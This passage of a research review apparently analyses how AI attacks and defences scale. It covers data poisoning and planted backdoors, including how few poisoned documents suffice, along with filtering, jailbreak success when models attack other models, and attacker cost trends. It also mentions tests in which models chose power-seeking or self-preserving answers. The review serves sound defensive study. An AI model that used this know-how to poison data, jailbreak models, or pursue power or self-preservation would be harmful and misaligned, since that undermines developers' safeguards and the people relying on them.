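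Souly and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern in fine-tuning. They increased the clean data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and their fitted formula implies that this increase raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only three or four. Other formulas might fit equally well, but they would also have to show a very weak dependence on clean data.

*SilentCall* (2026), a follow-up, supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not that the same number applies in every case. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs testing a hidden tool-use behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The behaviour never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and became common only from about 1,000. Later training can weaken planted behaviour, but the evidence on how this varies with scale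 conflicts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models retained less of the behaviour, while *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) suggests that they retain more.

The percentage does affect the general quality of the model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) fits the damage that randomly corrupted text does to predictions on clean text as C·ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share. Both C and a rise with model size. When ε is small, the increase in C raises the damage, while the increase in a lowers it.

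### Larger models learn more from each example

Souly and colleagues increased model size and training data together. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, kept the data fixed and varied the model. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each. They poisoned up to 2% of the examples to remove safety training, create political bias or plant a backdoor.

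Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behaviour. When safety training was removed, the harm score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.063 (standard error 0.020) for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. If the logarithm is natural, that is about 0.15 for a tenfold increase in size. The trend was also significant for political bias but not for the backdoor. The score itself, not its logarithm, is plotted against the logarithm of size, so these coefficients are not power-law exponents.

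An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), found a similar difference. With 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended errors as a 770-million-parameter model. Gemma 2 was an exception in the later study, where its larger versions appeared less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this might be because the smaller models were trained to imitate larger ones, or because the smallest model was unusually vulnerable.

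Together, the studies offer a plausible reason why the required number of poisoned documents stays nearly constant. More clean data may weaken the attack slightly, but a larger model learns more from each poisoned example, and the two effects roughly cancel.

### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents in the training set and a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 25,000. The filter multiplies the number needed by a hundred, but this factor doesn't grow with the model. Only a filter that catches a larger share as training sets grow would change the slope.

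Accidental leaks could also be large enough to matter. If a dangerous subject made up 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set and a filter missed 1% of it, the model would still train on 2.6 million tokens about the subject, roughly six times as many as in the 250 poisoned documents. The comparison is imperfect because the poisoned documents all repeat one simple association, while an expert's knowledge consists of many facts spread over many texts.

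This difference may reconcile the two lines of research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction between precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, and tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Filtering toxic text has sometimes made models less robust to attack.

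Even for knowledge, Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in larger models. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through, or from examples in its prompt. It might also infer the skill from harmless material, a possibility that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved. The paper also cites a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

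Better filters would postpone such a reversal. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the labels of an accurate token classifier, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Waiting until 40% of the way through training to start filtering reduced its effect about tenfold. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also discards more useful text.

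*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a method meant to make labelling errors less harmful. The method steers knowledge of the unwanted subject into a designated set of parameters, and unlabelled examples of that subject also tend to update that set. In a test on Wikipedia, it gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing knowledge of biology and retaining other knowledge. Such a method may become more useful as models grow. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, but developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to label their data.

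## How long each kind of gain lasts

Improving the constant by a factor of F gives a gain that lasts until attack effort has also grown by F, which takes log₂(F) doubling times. The length of a doubling time depends on what the attack uses, because the prices of computing time, queries to the target model, an attacking model's work and human experts' hours fall at very different rates.

### What makes attack effort grow

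Attackers on a fixed budget can do more each year. Processors perform more operations per dollar, and newer models get more out of each attempt. Software also automates work that experts used to do by hand, as in the UK AI Security Institute's automated search for universal jailbreaks. The closest measured proxy for this growth is the price of a fixed level of AI performance, which falls when either hardware or models improve.

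The fastest recent estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this is six times as fast as the fall in the cost of compute. If they are comparing exponential rates, the cost of compute falls only about 1.5-fold per year.

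Other estimates are lower. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. On advanced science questions, the annual fall ranged from 1.7-fold for the lowest band of scores to 31-fold for the highest. They attribute about threefold per year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

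In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that posted prices, adjusted for model quality, fell by only about half per year. Prices for the same models, tracked from month to month, fell by only about 10% per year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of the disagreement. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data, the ranking of models stayed almost the same, but the estimated rate changed by two thirds. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) similarly cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

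The table uses these rates to show how long a gain lasts if the attacker's budget stays the same. A tenfold gain means the attack needs ten times as much effort.

| What the attacker pays for | Price falls each year by a factor of | Tenfold gain lasts | Hundredfold gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to one particular model (Zhu) | 1.1 | 23 years | 46 years |
| Raw computation (Roodman and Bye) | 1.5 | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
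| Tokens, adjusted for model quality (Zhu) | 2.1 | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |
| A fixed benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues, low) | 5 | 17 months | 2.9 years |
| A fixed benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues, high) | 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| A fixed benchmark score (Roodman) | 13 | 11 months | 22 months |

Which row of the table applies depends on the attack. Someone who sends thousands of variations of a request to one commercial model pays that model's price, so a tenfold gain may well outlast the model. A gradient search on an open model mainly needs computation.

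If another model directs the attack, the attacker pays for both models. Suppose each attempt costs one cent for the attacking model and one cent for the target, and only the attacking model's price falls 13-fold per year. The cost of an attempt drops from 2 cents to 1.08 cents after one year and stays above 1 cent after that, so cheaper attacking models can at most double the number of attempts on a fixed budget. The last row applies only when the attacking model accounts for nearly all of the cost.

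Changes in the slope or the limit last longer than changes in the constant. Suppose an attack needs 10,000 times the effort an attacker can afford today, and that affordable effort grows 13-fold per year. The attack becomes affordable in 3.6 years, and a tenfold gain in the constant adds 11 months. If the power law starts at the attacker's present effort, halving its slope doubles the wait to 7.2 years. Even a high enough limit would stop only this attack, since a new method would have its own curve.

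### Attackers that fall behind and attackers that keep up

Prices describe an attacker of fixed skill, while *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when skill varies. The team had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, using four methods that imitate human persuasion. They first fine-tuned the attacking models to stop refusing, so that a low success rate would reflect lack of skill rather than refusals. Each attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and the team kept the result of the best method for each pair.

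Capability here is the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Averaged over targets, the attack success rate rose almost linearly with the attacker's score. It dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

For each target, they fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of the odds of success to the capability gap, which they defined as the difference between the two models' log odds of answering a test question correctly. With their median values, this is a power law:

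odds of success = 0.45·(O_A/O_T)^1.73

Here O_A and O_T are the attacker's and target's odds of a correct answer. When the two are equal, the attack succeeds on about 31% of requests.

Panfilov and colleagues used the formula to forecast the success of a human attacker, who they assumed would score 89.8%. The table applies the formula to increasingly capable targets. The last column is for an attacker that improves with every release and always has half the target's odds.

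| Target's score | Human attacker, fixed at 89.8% | Attacker that keeps up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 12% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 12% |
| 95% | 11% | 12% |
| 98% | 2% | 12% |

If this trend holds, people working alone will eventually be poor at finding jailbreaks, while attackers who upgrade their tools along with the models they target will succeed as often as they do now. A falling success rate among human safety testers could therefore mean only that the testers have fallen behind the models.

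The formula assumes that only the difference between the two scores matters, so equal improvements on both sides cancel exactly. But in the monitoring games of Engels and colleagues, the two sides had different slopes. The test also can't reliably separate very capable models, since a few mistakes in its answer key would matter at a score of 98%. Human attackers' capability isn't really fixed either, because people learn from earlier successes and use models as tools.

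Safety training can move a model off the trend. Three Llama 2 models and the smallest Llama 3 model were much harder to attack than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually strict safety training and, for the Llama 3 model, probably adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the trend again, so the extra protection evidently didn't carry over to new releases, and developers would have to build it in each time.

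A deployed model faces the opposite problem, because it stays the same while attackers improve. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less. Suppose the best attacker of this kind has a quarter of a new model's odds at release and catches up within a year. Under the formula, its success rate rises from 4% to 31%, even with the same target and no new attacks. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend testing deployed systems again whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

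### When a constant is enough

Improving only the constant is enough if the attacker's effort stops growing before it offsets the gain. One way to limit that effort is to cap the number of attempts. Suppose an attack works once in 100,000 attempts and a company closes any account after 20. A single account has a 0.02% chance of success, but an attacker with 10,000 accounts has an 86% chance. A tenfold improvement in the constant, to one success in a million attempts, lowers that attacker's chance to 18%. Closing accounts caps an attacker's total attempts only if new accounts are hard to get.

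Limits on prompt length do the same for many-shot attacks. The company sets the limit, so cheaper computation doesn't help the attacker, though combining the attack with another method can undo part of the gain. But customers want longer context windows, and each extension reduces the protection.

Attackers who want to make money won't pay more for an attack than it earns. If an attack costs $1 million today and would earn $50,000, this 20-fold margin lasts 14 months if the cost falls 13-fold per year, and about four years if it falls 2.1-fold. To last three years, the margin would have to be about 2,200-fold at the faster rate but only 9-fold at the slower one. Attackers with political aims may have no such limit on what they will pay.

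The margin needed also depends on how long the model stays in use. If a company hosts a model and retires it after a year, the margin has to cover only that year. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, so attackers will eventually overcome a gain in the constant if their resources keep growing.

Defenders can also renew the gain. If attack effort grows 13-fold per year, a developer with a release every six months has to multiply the effort an attack needs by 3.6 with each one to stay level. At 2.1-fold per year, a factor of 1.4 is enough. If each release only triples the effort needed while attack effort grows 13-fold per year, the attacker's position improves by a factor of 1.2 per release and about 6 over ten releases. Staying level also requires the gains from successive releases to multiply. If a new safeguard mostly blocks attacks the old one already blocked, it adds much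 less than its own test results suggest.

### When both sides invest more

Attack and defence often grow together, and their relative strength can change direction as they do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show this with a simple model of software flaws. A program has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and repairs D. Each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D)/N of having escaped the defender, so the expected number of usable flaws is

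A·(N − D)/N

as long as neither side's effort exceeds N. The table shows the results for 100 flaws. The slope in the last column is the percentage by which the attacker's effort must rise when the defender's rises by 1 percent.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Flaws the attacker must find to get one usable flaw | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
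| 50 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 99 |

When the attacker and defender both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws that the defender has missed. Once the defender has found half the flaws, further searching by both favours defence, because fewer flaws are left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a large enough army can defend the whole front.

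Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 when both sides spent more compute on a text classifier of fixed size. In this model of flaw-finding, a study that stopped before the defender had found half the flaws would also measure slopes below 1 and miss the later reversal. So a slope below 1 over a limited range doesn't prove that attackers will keep gaining.

The reversal depends on conditions that language models may not meet. The defender must be able to cover the whole attack surface, and a defence must work wherever the defender applies it. A software patch normally closes the flaw it targets, but training a model to refuse one wording of a request may leave many other wordings open. New abilities also create new weaknesses. Longer context windows, for example, made many-shot attacks possible. If N grows in proportion to both sides' effort, the defender always finds the same share of the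 flaws, and the number of usable flaws keeps rising.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the balance shifts towards defence when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. This may help developers, because they and attackers would probably find many of the same jailbreaks if they searched with similar models, and a developer can search with a new model before anyone outside the company has access to it.

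### Costs that curve upward

These time estimates all extend a curve beyond its last measured point. Canale's theorem on sums of power laws shows which way the estimate of the defender's correction cost is likely to be wrong. The table continues the earlier invented example, in which correcting two failures in a model of size N costs 10·N^0.5 + 0.1·N^1.5. The last column comes from a single power law fitted to the totals at N = 1 and N = 100.

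| N | First failure | Second failure | Total | Local slope | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.51 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 3,162 | 3,479 | 1.41 | 890 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 1.49 | 3,960 |

At N = 10,000, the real cost is about 25 times the prediction. The local slope is the average of the two exponents, weighted by each failure's share of the total. Canale shows that the slope rises at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents. A variance can't be negative, so the curve on logarithmic axes is straight if the exponents are equal and bends upward if they differ.

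The prediction is even worse if a developer overlooks the second failure, which is easy to do in the smallest model. A fit to the first failure alone would predict a cost of 1,000 at N = 10,000, about a hundredth of the true figure.

The theorem requires every term in the sum to be a positive power law with a fixed exponent. If a failure disappears in larger models, or its effect stops growing, a fit on small models can overestimate the effect of failures in larger ones. The theorem also applies to falling curves, which become flatter as the slowest-falling term makes up more of the total. If the share of unbroken requests followed such a sum, a short test would underestimate how many remain unbroken after a long attack. Biroli's curve for repeated attempts became steeper, so it can't have been a sum of this kind.

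### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions per day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested whether a small sample can predict the worst failure in a much larger one. For each request, they estimated the probability that a single reply would show the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities, p_max, tends to rise with the number of requests, n. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests the form

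−log p_max = c·n^(−b)

They fitted this line to the ten riskiest requests in the sample and extended it. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in a million chance of causing a serious failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The negative base-10 logarithm of the chance has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. On the extended line, each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two thirds again, giving 2.67 at 10,000 requests (a chance of about 1 in 460) and 1.78 at 100,000 (about 1 in 60). A developer could therefore predict a serious failure before observing one.

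To check their forecasts, the team had a model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the probability for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000.

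The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this figure and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error that large made little practical difference.

The extreme-value forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests in the sample.

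Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude). The method also did well at predicting how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

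Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. They also assumed that later requests would resemble earlier ones, but attackers change their methods when an attempt fails. They expect the line to continue to billions of requests but could not test this, and a finite test set can produce a misleading slope.

### How far a fitted slope can be trusted

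Data spanning only two or three orders of magnitude give weak support for long-run claims. Canale's exponent for defending text classifiers was 0.60, plus or minus 0.18. That uncertainty changes the predicted cost by a factor of 1.5 in either direction for models ten times as large, 3.5 for models a thousand times as large, and 12 for models a million times as large. These factors don't include the larger risk that the curve changes shape.

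How much time a measured range of attack effort covers depends on how fast effort grows. At 13-fold per year, effort grows a thousandfold in 2.7 years and by eleven orders of magnitude in a decade. At 2.1-fold per year, a thousandfold increase takes about a decade. A study that covers a thousandfold range of effort can therefore reasonably inform decisions about the next release or two, but at the faster rate it can't support a promise about the next ten years.

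The objection applies more strongly to optimistic claims than to pessimistic ones. Researchers need to know the curve only up to the effort attackers will soon reach to show that a gain in the constant will soon run out. But a flatter slope or a limit would protect a model for decades only if the curve kept its shape far beyond anything they have tested, which is much harder to show.

Developers can rely less on long extrapolations by measuring again as scale grows. Canale recommends reporting the local slope at the largest sizes alongside the overall fit, since a rising slope is an early sign that costs will exceed the forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to live traffic, where the highest probability observed so far would help a developer estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk.
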